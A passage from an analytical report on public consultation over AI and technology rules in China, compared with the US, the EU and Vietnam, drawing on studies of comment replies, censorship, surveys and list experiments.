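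For *Notice the Comment?* (2022), Balla, Wan and colleagues searched 58 Chinese government websites in the summer of 2020 and found 16 that published both replies and at least a summary of the comments. Two belonged to central government bodies, the transport ministry and the central bank, and the rest to provinces and cities. The 16 sites had posted 1,233 consultations since 2004. Seven of the sites, all local, also published the full text of individual comments with a reply to each, which gave the researchers 653 comments to read.

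Most of these comments were a few sentences long. Forty percent asked for a change to a specific provision, and 8 percent mentioned the writer's professional expertise or personal experience. Among the 560 that dealt directly with the draft, 87 percent were neutral in tone, 9 percent favourable and 4 percent critical. The governments chose which comments to post, however, and may have left out the harsher ones.

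### Which comments get a reply

The 16 governments replied publicly in 49 percent of their consultations. In the others, they did not disclose whether anyone had commented. The replies came an average of 49 days after the deadline, although a few governments published theirs before the comment period ended.

Many replies covered all the comments at once. After a consultation on river traffic safety, for instance, the transport ministry reported 221 comments, listed the main subjects, said it planned to adopt 53 and reject 167, and thanked the public. Of the 382 replies that took a position on the comments, 72 percent agreed with all or most of them and 63 percent gave reasons. The governments that answered comments one by one agreed less often, accepting 40 percent, rejecting 49 percent and partly accepting the rest, but they gave a reason 85 percent of the time.

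A government can agree with a public comment without committing to much. One person asked Jiangsu province to change its education plan so that it would "steadily advance" reform of school examinations and admissions. The education bureau agreed and promised to "actively and prudently advance" it.

Balla and colleagues then tested what made a difference to the replies:

| Factor | Associated with |
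|---|---|
| Central ministry instead of local government | Replies 42 days later, 626 characters shorter and less likely to agree |
| More comments on a draft | A public reply more likely, but no longer and no more favourable |
| Critical comment | Longer reply, more likely to give reasons, less likely to agree |
| Longer comment | Longer reply, more likely to give reasons |
| Commenter's organisation named | Longer reply, no more likely to agree |
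| Request for a specific change | Shorter reply, less likely to agree |
| Expertise or personal experience mentioned | No clear difference |

Some of these results are weakly supported. The result on the number of comments is statistically significant only at a loose threshold, and the result on criticism depends on about twenty critical comments.

The last two rows fit poorly with the view that the government consults to learn. Officials who needed information should have welcomed specific proposals and first-hand experience. But specific requests are easier to refuse than vague ones, which might explain part of the pattern. The attention to criticism fits the learning view better, but it also fits a government that wants to calm people.

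Balla and colleagues did not check whether the governments changed their texts as promised, and they warn that the favourable replies could be just for show. They cite one study that did check, in which Yoel Kornreich examined the comments on a national health care reform in 2008. He found that the government was more likely to change a provision if more people had asked for the change. That consultation was unusually prominent, with tens of thousands of comments, and took place before Xi came to power.

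### How advocates use a comment period

To study China's Charity Law, which the legislature passed in 2016 and revised in 2023, Teets interviewed people at five charities and research institutes and compared reports of expert conferences with successive drafts of the law. Campaigners normally find Chinese officials hard to reach, but while a draft is open for comment, they can legitimately approach officials, hold meetings and publish recommendations.

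The experts got some of what they wanted. They had pressed for easier public fundraising, and the revised law lets a charity apply for permission after one year of registration instead of two. The China Foundation Forum found two articles in a later draft that closely matched its own report, but nobody had told it that the drafters had accepted its suggestions. Friends of Nature, an environmental group with good personal connections to officials, often learned in advance whether its suggestions had been accepted, while smaller groups had to look for theirs in the next draft.

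The drafters also influenced the experts. The drafters cared about which level of government should supervise charities, a subject the experts had hardly raised. They returned to it in each draft, and by the last round of conferences the experts were discussing it too.

Ordinary commenters may have influenced the rules on crowdfunding. After several scandals over people who raised money online for medical bills, many people commented on crowdfunding, and the revised law regulates it more strictly. An interviewee at a small foundation thought the number of commenters was what counted in the public comment system, but Teets concludes that who comments generally matters more. The China Foundation Forum's representative was more cynical, saying the government would reject a suggestion that was "too advanced for the times" however many people made it and however famous they were.

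### Whether taking part makes people more satisfied

In Truex's randomised experiment, reported in *Consultative Authoritarianism and Its Limits*, only less educated and politically excluded people became more satisfied with the regime after seeing the legislature's comment portals. They also saw the government as more responsive, although they had the least influence to begin with.

Using a portal can affect people differently from seeing one. In *Participation Disenchants*, Bogs combined survey data with online fieldwork and found that Chinese citizens who took part in politics online for the first time came away less convinced that they could influence anything that way. This is weaker evidence of cause and effect than a randomised experiment, because people who decide to take part may differ from those who don't. The study also covers more than comments on draft laws. If both findings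 hold, the government gains most from people who know about the portals but never use them.

### Comments on national technology laws

China's national legislature publishes the number of comments it receives but not the comments themselves. In *Report on the Work of the Standing Committee* (Zhao, 2026), its chairman reported 364,000 comments and suggestions for 2025 and said that the drafters had accepted many of them and provided feedback. Very few of the comments were about technology.

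| Draft law | People or organisations | Comments |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign Investment Law, in force from 2020 | 391 | 1,399 |
| Data Security Law, first draft, 2020 | Not given | 651 |
| Public security penalties, 2023 | About 100,000 | Over 120,000 |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2025 | Not given | 162 |

The data security figure comes from Trivium China's *More work needed on Data Security Law* (2020). Xinhua's *Public input sought on multiple draft laws, revisions in China* (2020) reported that drafts on rural development, biosecurity, copyright and other subjects together drew more than 198,000 suggestions that same summer. Horsley told Barry that even the response to the Foreign Investment Law "doesn't seem like a whole lot".

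China Daily's *China weighs draft amendment to cybersecurity law* (2025) reported 162 opinions on the Cybersecurity Law, which seems very few for a country with over a billion internet users. People may have felt they had already given their views, since NPC Observer's *Cybersecurity Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2025) lists two earlier rounds of comment on the amendment, in 2022 and in spring 2025. One submission can also represent many companies, as when the US-China Business Council commented on a draft privacy law in 2021 on behalf of more than 240.

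This amendment brought AI into the Cybersecurity Law, but the public seems to have had no chance to comment on the AI provisions. The legislature accepted comments from 12 September to 11 October 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National People’s Congress opened public consultation on Cybersecurity Law (Draft Amendment)*. On 23 October a spokesman announced that the version going to the next session added provisions on AI, as Xinhua's *Draft law amendment highlights AI safety, development* (2025) reported. The Standing Committee passed the law five days later.

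It also added an article that places cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership. Geopolitechs' *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* attributes this article to a suggestion from members of the legislature who wanted the law to reflect Xi's vision of China as a "cyber power". By contrast, outsiders cannot trace what happened to the 162 opinions.

China's legislature explains its revisions in reports to its Standing Committee, but these reports rarely distinguish the public's suggestions from everyone else's. Its December 2025 report on a draft environmental code said that "some Standing Committee members" had wanted a mention of ecological culture and that the drafters agreed. The public had also commented on that draft. An older report, translated in DigiChina's *The Situation of the Revision of the Cybersecurity Law (Draft)*, credits one suggestion jointly to committee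 members, localities, departments and members of the public.

China's law on public security penalties shows that people will comment in large numbers if they understand a draft and feel threatened by it. One draft would have let the police punish vaguely defined acts that harmed "national sentiments". *Political Persuasion in the Information Age*, an experiment on whether online content could persuade people to send the government feedback on the draft, mentions that 100,000 people responded within a month. After this public outcry, the legislature dropped the clause about values from its next draft, in 2024. The comments may not have been decisive, because legal scholars had also criticised the clause in public. No Chinese AI rule is known to have drawn a response on this scale.

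### Whether business dominates everywhere

A defender of the Chinese system could object, with good reason, that consultation in democracies mostly serves companies too. Balla and Xie cite several studies which found that American businesses are the most active participants in rulemaking. Most American consultations also draw few comments. Across 463 regulatory actions that the US Department of Transportation completed between 1995 and 2003, the median number of comments was 13. One legal scholar compared the American procedure to Kabuki theatre, and other research has found that comments usually don't lead to major changes between the draft and the final rule.

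Business seems less dominant in the Chinese comments that researchers have been able to read. This is weak evidence about AI rules, though, because Guangzhou's rules on electric bicycles attract cyclists, while a rule on training data attracts AI companies. Liu and Yu's *The road ahead for China's draft privacy bill* describes a large response to the first draft of China's privacy law from industry and other organisations inside and outside the country. Companies also have less need to comment publicly if officials invite them to meetings.

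Foreign companies have had mixed results from commenting on Chinese draft laws. Barry reports that after the US-China Business Council and similar groups commented on the Foreign Investment Law, the drafters added a ban on officials disclosing trade secrets. The ban reflected what the council called the spirit of the groups' proposed wording, though not the exact words. The council also objected to the privacy law's requirement to store certain personal data in China, and objected again when the second draft kept it. The Chinese government will listen to business, but less so when it thinks security is at stake.

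The right to send a comment is fairly broad in China, and critics of the government can use it too. Human Rights Watch sent its *HRW Submission on the draft Cybersecurity Law* (2015) to the legislature through the ordinary channel. It is much harder to find out what happened to a comment than to send one.

### Two consultations on AI in democracies

In February 2025 the White House's science office asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain. It published the 10,068 comments it received by mid-March, which came from individuals, companies, universities and campaign groups. OpenAI and Google asked the federal government to override state laws on AI and to protect their ability to train models on copyrighted work. More than 400 people from the entertainment industry, many of them famous, signed a letter asking the government not to weaken copyright.

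The plan, published in July 2025, told federal agencies to consider a state's AI rules when deciding on funding, which gave the companies part of what they wanted. It did not mention copyright, so neither side won on that issue. It also did not explain how the office had weighed the comments. The office had no duty to explain this, because it was writing a policy plan rather than a binding regulation. In this respect, an American who commented was no better off than someone who emailed the CAC, and arguably worse off, because the CAC at least publishes a draft to comment on.

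The European Commission consulted on its white paper on AI, an outline of possible legislation, between February and June 2020. It received 1,215 responses, including 406 from citizens, 352 from companies and business associations, 160 from civil society groups, 152 from academic institutions and 73 from public authorities. Businesses sent less than a third of the responses, though companies generally have more resources than citizens to write a detailed one.

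Many companies wanted binding duties only for high-risk uses of AI, and most of the duties in the law the Commission proposed in April 2021 applied to those uses. More than a quarter of respondents wanted a general ban on remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, in public places. The proposal banned the police from using it in real time but allowed exceptions, so these respondents got only part of what they wanted. The elected European Parliament and the member states' governments then spent about three years changing the text.

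Both consultations took place before there was a legal text, so they are not direct counterparts to the CAC's. Ordinary American rulemaking is a closer match.

| | CAC's AI rules | US agency regulations | US AI Action Plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders read the comments? | No | Generally yes | Yes | Generally yes |
| Must officials give public reasons? | Not for how they treated comments | Yes, including on significant comments | No | Yes, for the law as a whole |
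| Can a court strike down the result? | No | Yes | Not the plan itself | Yes |
| Can voters remove those responsible? | No | Yes, through the president and Congress | Yes, through the president | Yes, through parliament and national governments |

Public consultations in the United States and China are similar in several ways. American comment periods last 39 days on average, compared with about 30 for the CAC, and a typical consultation in either country attracts few people. Officials in both often keep a draft's main features. Companies have advantages in both systems, and neither guarantees that an individual's comment will change anything.

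China and democracies differ much more in what happens after people comment. If an American agency ignores a serious objection, the objector can sue, and judges may send the rule back because the agency failed to explain itself. Companies benefit most because they can afford the lawyers, but campaign groups sue too. Journalists could read OpenAI's submission on the Action Plan, compare it with the final plan and report on it. Chinese journalists can't do this with a comment that ByteDance or Tencent sends to the CAC, and they have less freedom to publish what they find.

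Elections are a less precise way to influence AI rules, since hardly anyone chooses a president over a rule on training data, and a voter can't reward a government for one clause and punish it for another. Their effect is mostly indirect, because politicians who might lose office have a reason to notice when a rule makes people angry. Chinese leaders also watch for public anger, as they did with the delivery riders and the law on national sentiments, but they decide for themselves when it is serious enough to matter.

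China could publish comments and explain decisions without holding elections. Twelve of its provinces already disclosed something about the content of the comments they received in 2021, and some cities reply to each comment. The CAC could do the same for its AI rules.

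## Opinions that never reach the regulator

Even if the CAC published every comment it received, the comments wouldn't show what people had wanted to say but didn't. Some people never see the arguments against a draft because censors have deleted them. Others decide that criticising a rule isn't worth the risk. On some subjects, the government never publishes a draft for comment.

### What Chinese censors delete

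Chinese censors leave a surprising amount of criticism online. King, Pan and Roberts tracked posts on 1,382 Chinese websites during the first half of 2011 for *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013). Their software downloaded posts before the censors reached them and later checked which had disappeared. Internet companies employ many of the censors, because the government can fine a company or shut it down for not deleting enough. In the three cases the researchers monitored most closely, the vast majority of deletions came within 24 hours.

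The researchers chose 85 topics, ranging from the dissident artist Ai Weiwei to a popular online game. They collected about 3.7 million posts and analysed a random sample of 127,283. Censors had deleted roughly 13 percent of all posts. A topic's political sensitivity explained little of the deletion. Censors removed 24 percent of posts on topics the researchers had rated highly sensitive in advance, and 16 or 17 percent on the others.

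Events explained much more of the deletion than topics did. King and colleagues found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and identified what set off each one. They then subtracted the share of posts deleted on the same topic at calmer times from the share deleted during the burst. The difference averaged 27 percentage points for events with the potential to bring people together in collective action, such as protests. It averaged −1 point for government policies and −4 points for other news.

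Censors were about as likely to delete posts that supported the government as posts that attacked it. They deleted about 80 percent of posts on either side during three collective action events, including protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10 percent on either side about the one-child policy, corruption and food prices. They left up a post that called the one-child policy "brutal", but removed one that praised the government's compensation policy and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings over the demolition of his home. King and colleagues concluded that censors let individuals criticize the government but suppress posts tied to collective action.

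On this evidence, someone in China could probably post a complaint about a chatbot rule. It would be riskier to persuade ten thousand people to email the CAC the same complaint, which is an ordinary tactic for American campaign groups. A comment period therefore suits those who can write a convincing letter on their own, mainly companies, law firms and professors.

Censors tolerated attacks on "every policy except the one they implement", as King and colleagues put it. They deleted criticism of themselves at a high rate throughout the six months, regardless of events. This matters for AI because the CAC's AI rules are partly censorship rules, so an objection to what a chatbot must refuse to discuss is close to criticism of the censors. The data are from 2011, before Xi Jinping took power and before the CAC took charge of online content, and censors may tolerate less now.

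### Criticism the government invited

Gueorguiev and Malesky (2019), in *Consultation and Selective Censorship in China*, point out that many posts in this sample coincided with official campaigns asking for critical input on policy proposals. Censors had an obvious reason to leave such criticism alone, so counting it together with unsolicited criticism could make them look more tolerant than they were.

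Some invented figures show how this could happen. Suppose censors delete 15 percent of supportive posts at all times, but 5 percent of critical posts during a consultation and 25 percent at other times. If half of the critical posts come from consultations, censors delete 15 percent of criticism overall, the same share as for support. A researcher who compared only the overall rates would conclude that criticism made no difference, although outside consultations it raised the chance of deletion by two-thirds.

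Gueorguiev and Malesky reanalysed the aggregate data and studied the instructions that censors receive. They kept the finding about collective action but concluded that it should be stated more conservatively. If they are right, the weeks when a draft is open for comment should be the safest time to criticise it.

### Why people hold back

King and colleagues could not observe the posts that people decided not to write. They suspected that the unwritten ones were fewer than the posts they could see but of more interest to the government. Journalists, however, know a good deal about what they themselves leave out.

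In *The Dilemma of Criticism*, Shao asked about 60 Chinese media professionals to rate how sensitive hypothetical stories would be. A score of 1 meant journalists could report freely, 5 meant they could only reprint the standard version from state media, and 7 meant even state media would avoid the subject. Stories scored higher when they challenged the Party's leading role, but reporting the government's failure to provide good services did not raise the score unless the story also contained a political challenge. Shao classifies a call for stricter Party supervision of corrupt officials as a weak political challenge and a call for free media and universal suffrage as a strong one.

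Shao's sample is small and includes only journalists who could be reached by email or social media. But if the distinction holds for AI, it is fairly safe to complain that a chatbot leaks personal data and dangerous to complain that the Party should not decide what the chatbot says about history. Officials reading the comments on a draft would then see many about data but very few about history, and could easily mistake this for agreement on the political clauses.

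Chinese internet users also know that they are easy to identify. Hu Ling, who studies internet law at Peking University, said in an interview carried by the news site Huanqiu that platforms have mostly verified their users through phone numbers, which people must buy under their real names. People may also stay silent for other reasons, such as not expecting an answer, so a regulator that receives no comments can't tell whether people were afraid or uninterested.

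### Subjects that stay closed

Fear and censorship make no difference where the government does not ask for comments at all. Brussee found that the CAC had not asked for comments on any document issued under its Party name, or on its policy documents. NPC Observer lists two public consultations under that Party name on amending the Cybersecurity Law, but these are only a partial exception because the text was a state law that the legislature would later pass, not a Party document.

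A draft's scope can also exclude some subjects from consultation. The five main AI rules cover services for the public, and none sets general limits on how the police or the army use AI. Someone worried about predictive policing could mention it in a comment on the companion chatbot rules, but officials could reasonably reply that it had nothing to do with the draft.

### The national network identity

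A draft on a national online identity shows how these obstacles work together. The CAC and the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police, published it on 26 July 2024. It wasn't an AI rule, but it went through the same kind of comment period and raised similar questions about privacy and surveillance.

According to ARTICLE 19 (2025), a group that campaigns for free expression, users register through an app with their national identity card and a facial recognition scan. They receive a "web number" and a "web certificate", which they can use to log in to other services. The draft made the system voluntary. In their explanation, the drafters argued that platforms had been using the real-name rules as a pretext to collect too much personal information. With the new system, a platform could confirm that a user was a real person without seeing their name or identity number. State media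 also defended the plan. The East is Read's *Beijing's online ID initiative ignites debate* translates part of a Xinhua interview that cited three existing laws as the plan's legal basis.

Critics worried more about the state than about the platforms. Biometric Update's *China censors online criticism of digital ID plan* reported fears that the voluntary digital ID would become compulsory and help the government monitor people online. USAGM's *China's proposal to create a cyber ID system faces criticism* (2024) reported that many users feared the plan, presented as protecting their personal information, would do the opposite. The best-known critic was Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

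Censors deleted critical posts from social media, including Lao's. Nationality for All, a rights organisation, notes that the deletions made critics sceptical of the whole consultation. The deletions are evidence against the idea that an open comment period protects criticism, though this is only one case. They fit better with King and colleagues' findings about criticism of the censors, because the CAC was proposing a tool for controlling the internet.

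The deletions mainly kept Lao's argument from other citizens, who might have found it convincing and sent comments of their own. Those citizens could still read Hu's interview, which explained how the system would work and presented it as one more way to log in. People could also still email the ministry, and Lao's opinion still reached the authorities, since a censor has to read a post, or at least notice it, before deciding to remove it.

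The timing gave people another reason to doubt that their comments would matter, because the government had already built the system and was rolling it out. The ministry had uploaded a pilot version of the app in June 2023, according to a timeline by the China Media Project, a research group. A trial of the system began in 81 apps, including WeChat and the shopping platform Taobao, on 6 August 2024, with 19 days left for comments.

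Official sources counted more than 17,000 comments on the plan, over a hundred times as many as the 162 opinions on the Cybersecurity Law amendment in 2025, so censorship did not silence everyone. The government reported that the media and internet users supported the plan's protection of personal information. Outsiders can't check this without the comments, and many commenters may have seen only the government's side of the argument.

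The final measures came out on 23 May 2025, nine months after comments closed, and took effect on 15 July. Their opening articles differ from the draft in several ways:

| Subject | Draft, July 2024 | Final text, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issuing agencies | Ministry of Public Security and CAC | Those two, plus the agencies for civil affairs, culture and tourism, health, and broadcasting |
| Legal basis | Laws on cybersecurity, data security, personal information and telecoms fraud | The same four, plus the law on protecting minors |
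| Strategy the measures serve | Trusted network identity | Trusted digital identity |
| Definition of the web number | Corresponds one-to-one to a person's identity | Corresponds to a person's identity |
| Economic aim | Promote the development of the digital economy | Support its healthy and orderly development |

These changes offered little reassurance to anyone who feared that the identity would spread. The draft had already provided for government departments, industries and internet services to use the number, and the final text kept that sentence unchanged. Under the draft, the four additional agencies already had to promote the system. The changes look more like the result of talks between ministries than a response to Lao. The measures still provide that people "can" use the number. An official told China Daily that it lets them identify themselves "anonymously", but it hides their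 identity only from the platforms, because the state-run service can identify the holder of each number. According to Biometric Update's *China approves Cyberspace IDs as part of federated identity scheme*, the ministry announced that more than six million people had activated one.

Public criticism of a draft sometimes works in China, as it seems to have done against the proposed ban on harming "national sentiments". The legislature dropped the ban in June 2024, a month before the network identity draft appeared, and described the banned acts explicitly instead, according to Caixin's *Draft Law Drops Clause That Bans ‘Hurting the Spirit and Feelings’* (2024). The legislature could remove that one clause and keep the rest of a long law on minor offences, whereas critics of the network identity objected to the system itself.

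### What people say they want from AI rules

A survey can reach people who would never write to a regulator. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 adults in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,036 in China. They used online panels from the polling company Dynata, with quotas for age, gender and education.

Most people will say that they want both safety and innovation, so Lundgren and Tallberg made them choose. Each respondent saw nine pairs of imaginary proposals for regulating AI at work, in policing or in war. A proposal aimed either to protect people's safety or to promote innovation. Either the government or technology firms would write the rules, and the rules would be either national or international. The computer combined these features at random. The effect of a feature is therefore the difference in how often people chose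 proposals with it and without it:

effect of safety = P(chosen | safety) − P(chosen | innovation)

These are the effects in percentage points, where a minus sign means that people preferred the alternative:

| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
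| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0 | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3 | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Respondents overall preferred safety by about 12 points, but those in China preferred it by only about one. The Chinese result is not statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level (p = 0.072). It is significant without the weights that correct for an unrepresentative sample, but the preference is still tiny. Chinese respondents cared much more about who writes the rules. They had the strongest preference for government in the survey and were the only ones who clearly preferred national rules.

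They agreed more strongly than respondents in any other country that AI requires regulation, averaging 5.59 on a seven-point scale. They were also the most optimistic about AI, and across the survey, people who saw AI as an opportunity cared less about safety. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India may put more weight on economic growth.

The sample may exaggerate the Chinese results, because 46 percent of the Chinese respondents had higher education, well above the share in the population. Across the seven countries, respondents with high education, high incomes and professional jobs favoured safety about 8.5 points less than people with none of these, and favoured government control about 8.6 points more. If this pattern holds within China, less educated people there may want more safety and less government control than the survey suggests.

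China's actual rules are much like the ones these respondents chose. They are national rules written by the government, and they try to balance safety with development. The article on AI that the legislature added to the Cybersecurity Law in 2025 also tries to strike this balance, according to Xinhua's *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development* (2025). The survey's figures imply that Chinese respondents would choose a national, government-written proposal about 57 percent of the time if it promoted innovation and 58 percent if it promoted safety. They would choose an international proposal from technology firms that promoted innovation only 42 percent of the time. Lundgren and Tallberg describe China's preference for national over international rules as out of line with public opinion, but they are comparing it with opinion in all seven countries, not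 in China.

However, agreement on these three features is little evidence of what people value. The survey question was about people's safety, which is different from the security of the state. Protecting users from addiction would count as safety, and the CAC weakened that protection for adults in the generative AI rules. The survey had no questions about whether chatbots should uphold core socialist values, or whether adults should be free to have an AI partner. Someone could want the government to regulate AI and still dislike much of what the Chinese government requires.

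### Private opinions and public answers

Survey respondents may also hide what they think. King and colleagues mention people's possible unwillingness to express themselves freely as a weakness of surveys in China. The economist Timur Kuran coined the term preference falsification for this behavior and was particularly interested in how it reinforces itself. If everyone hides the same opinion, each person thinks few others share it and so has more reason to keep hiding it. Deleting criticism strengthens this effect.

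Researchers can use a list experiment to estimate how much people falsify their views. They randomly divide respondents into two groups and ask each person how many statements on a list they agree with, but not which ones. One group sees only harmless statements, such as "I own a bicycle". The other sees the same list plus a sensitive statement. Nobody can tell from a total of two whether a particular person agreed with the sensitive statement, but the difference between the two groups' averages estimates the share of people who did.

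Suppose the added statement is "The government should decide what chatbots may say about history". With three harmless statements, the first group agrees with 1.5 on average. The second group, which sees four, agrees with 2.1. The estimated support is then 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, or 60 percent. If 90 percent agree when an interviewer asks them directly, people have overstated their support by about 30 points. (These figures are invented.)

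The harmless statements add noise, which makes the estimate less precise than one from a direct question. If each group has 1,000 people and their totals have a standard deviation of 0.9, the margin of error is about 8 points. A direct question to all 2,000 people, 90 percent of whom agree, has a margin of little more than one point. The method also doesn't hide every answer. A person in the second group who answers "none" reveals that they reject the sensitive statement, so researchers try to include at least one harmless statement that nearly everybody accepts. Some people also lose count when a list gets longer, which makes support look lower than it is.

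List experiments in China have found much less support for the regime than direct questions have. In *Self-Censorship of Regime Support in Authoritarian States* (2019), Darrel Robinson and Marcus Tannenberg ran four in an online survey and found support 24.5 to 26.5 percentage points lower than when they asked directly. In *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* (2024), Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick found that more than 90 percent of respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 percent did so in list experiments. They regard even this as an upper limit, since some people may not trust the list to hide their views.

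Scholars disagree about the reason for the gap. Carter and colleagues attribute it to fear of repression. In *Who Is Afraid of the Chinese State?* (2018), Daniela Stockmann, Ashley Esarey and Jie Zhang questioned whether fear explains why people overreport their trust in the government. Some people may simply give the answer they think is proper, as people everywhere do when pollsters ask whether they vote. Either way, the direct answers overstate support. But even in the lower estimates, at least half of respondents support the Party, so it would be wrong to assume that most Chinese people secretly reject its rules.

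### Which answers about AI to believe

These experiments measured support for the regime, and people have less reason to lie about AI. How much less depends on the question. The following estimates are judgements based on how sensitive each question is, since nobody appears to have measured the distortion for AI:

| Question | Risk of distortion in China | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Should safety or innovation come first? | Low, as the government endorses both | None in particular |
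| Does AI require regulation? | Fairly low, though the government already regulates it | Slightly more agreement |
| Should the government or companies write the rules? | Moderate | More support for government |
| Should China cooperate abroad at some cost to its sovereignty? | Moderate | Less support for cooperation |
| Do you have confidence in the government? | High | More confidence |
| Should the Party decide what chatbots say about history? | High | More agreement |
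| Do you have an AI partner? | Low politically, but embarrassing | Fewer admissions |

Chinese respondents' weak preference for safety is therefore probably real, or at least not a product of fear. It also fits their optimism about AI.

The 10.5-point preference for government is less certain. Choosing between two proposals partly hides a respondent's opinion, because someone who picks the technology firms' proposal might have liked its other features. But the proposals had only three features, and the survey excluded identical pairs, so a pair could differ in seven ways. In one of these, only the author of the rules differs, which means that respondents had to choose openly between the government and the firms in about one comparison in seven.

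A small group of cautious respondents could produce the whole 10.5-point effect. The government and the firms were on opposite sides in four of the seven combinations. If the cautious respondents always chose the government in those cases and everyone else was indifferent, they would have to make up 10.5 ÷ (4/7), or about 18 percent, of the sample. That is less than the roughly 25 percent who seem to overstate their support for the regime. But preferring the government to technology firms is a much milder statement than supporting the Party. British and German respondents, who had nothing to fear, also preferred government by more than 5 points, so at least part of the Chinese preference is probably sincere.

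The narrow spread of the Chinese answers is another reason for caution. On whether AI requires regulation, the standard deviation was 1.00 in China and between 1.44 and 1.97 in the other six countries. Chinese respondents may agree with each other more than people elsewhere do, or some may have looked for the answer least likely to stand out.

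## Consultation on AI laws in Vietnam, Kazakhstan, Russia and the Gulf

China's regulators have mostly eased the duties that companies find hardest to meet and kept the political clauses. This could be peculiar to the CAC, so this section covers other states whose citizens cannot vote their rulers out. Russia and Kazakhstan hold elections, but these could not remove the leadership. Vietnam and Russia are the best tests because each published a draft AI law, heard complaints and then passed a different text. The public record is much thinner for Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.

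### Vietnam's three weeks

In late August 2025, Vietnam's government told its Ministry of Science and Technology to draft an AI law. Nguyen and Do write in *Vietnam's draft AI Law* that the ministry "rushed the draft out" a month later. It accepted comments from 29 September to 20 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Vietnam*. That was about nine days less than the CAC usually allows.

The draft also changed while people were commenting on it. The Vietnam Chamber of Commerce and Industry (VCCI) website for draft laws carries version 2.0 of the National Assembly's draft, *Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 6 October, and version 5.0, *Dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2025), dated 10 October. The later version added activities that affect users in Vietnam, wherever those activities take place. Anyone who spent the first week studying the draft may have commented on clauses that no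 longer existed.

On 15 October VCCI, the ministry and a National Assembly committee held a workshop on the draft. Scholars, lawyers, journalists and businesspeople attended (VietnamPlus, *Vietnam needs legal framework for safe, transparent AI development*). VCCI's head of legal affairs, Dau Anh Tuan, asked for simpler registration and disclosure, and warned that "legal rigidity will stifle creativity" (Song Hà, 2025, *Vietnam's AI law*). VCCI also put several companies' written comments online, so outsiders can compare at least some requests with the result.

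The National Assembly passed the law on 10 December with 429 of 434 deputies in favour, according to VnExpress' *National Assembly passes first-ever Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025). VGP, the government's news service, has published a full translation, *Viet Nam's Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Companies got much of what they asked for on checks before release. The draft would have required some high-risk systems to pass tests in a controlled environment, according to Digital Policy Alert. In *Gop y Du thao Luat AI* (2025), LuatVietnam, a legal-information website that runs its own AI assistant, asked for more flexibility so that the checks would not delay new products. Under the final law, only systems on a list issued by the prime minister need a certificate from an outside body, and providers of other high-risk systems may assess their own systems.

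The technology company FPT wanted the state to provide guidelines, templates and expert help, as well as "sandboxes" where companies can try out products under supervision. FPT's *Y kien dong gop du thao Luat AI* (2025) cited a testing framework in Singapore as a model. The final law provides for sandboxes, as well as free templates, self-assessment tools and training for small companies. Tuan had already praised the draft for including controlled testing, so the sandboxes were not a concession.

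Less predictably, EuroCham, which represents European companies in Vietnam, objected to the draft's exemption for AI that developers had not yet put on the market, which it thought left a legal gap. The final law drops this exemption and excludes only AI used solely for defence, security and cryptography. In China, by contrast, the CAC added an exemption for research. Vietnam's change may make little difference in practice, since most of the law's duties begin when a provider puts a system into service.

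People whom AI systems might watch or rate lost the most. The draft banned police from using real-time biometric identification in public, with exceptions. It also banned large biometric databases, emotion recognition at work and in schools, and social scoring, in which the state or companies rate individuals' trustworthiness. The final law's list of prohibited acts includes none of these practices, although it does forbid using AI for anything that other laws prohibit.

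It is unclear who wanted the bans removed. The local law firm Lexcomm had complained in *Y kien dong gop du thao Luat AI* (2025) that no Vietnamese rule defined social scoring and that several other bans were too vague to comply with. But vagueness alone doesn't explain the deletions, because Lexcomm also objected to the wording of a ban on exploiting vulnerable people in ways that harm them or others, and the legislature kept that ban with almost the same wording. The police had an obvious interest in removing the ban on biometric identification, but if they asked for this, they did not do so publicly.

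Foreign software companies had less success. BSA's *Vietnam* (2025), a submission from a lobby group whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, asked the ministry to remove requirements to keep data in the country. The final law requires important applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure. It also requires foreign providers of high-risk systems to have a legal contact in Vietnam.

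The law leaves many details to government decrees, and the ministry gave people even less time to comment on the main one. According to BSA (2026), the comment period lasted six days, including a weekend, less than a month before the law took effect on 1 March 2026. BSA pointed out that the draft decree would require a local contact from every foreign provider, not only those with high-risk systems. Its argument that the law requires incident reports only for high-risk systems is weaker, since the law's article on incidents covers serious incidents in any AI system. Companies at least have until March 2027 to bring most existing systems into compliance, or September 2027 for those in health, education and finance, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam Artificial Intelligence Law foundation and outlook* (2026).

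The Vietnamese law contains little about national values. One of its principles requires compliance with the "ethical standards and cultural values of Viet Nam", but the law does not list them, and a separate article on AI ethics does not mention them. The law is more specific about language, committing the state to supporting AI models in Vietnamese and in the languages of ethnic minorities. This is one of the few provisions in any of these laws that recognises differences among a country's people.

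Vietnam's Communist Party had decided the purpose of the country's AI law in advance. One justification for the law, quoted in Vietnam Investment Review's *Vietnam’s first AI Law to take effect from March 2026* (2025), was the need to "institutionalise the Politburo's resolutions".

### What an invitation to comment does to a firm

VCCI had earlier taken part in one of the few experiments on public comment under an authoritarian government. In *Participation, Government Legitimacy, and Regulatory Compliance in Emerging Economies*, Malesky and Taussig tested whether firms obey a regulation more when asked for their opinion of it. Since 2008, Vietnamese law had required ministries to post drafts for at least 60 days, but many ministries did so poorly or not at all.

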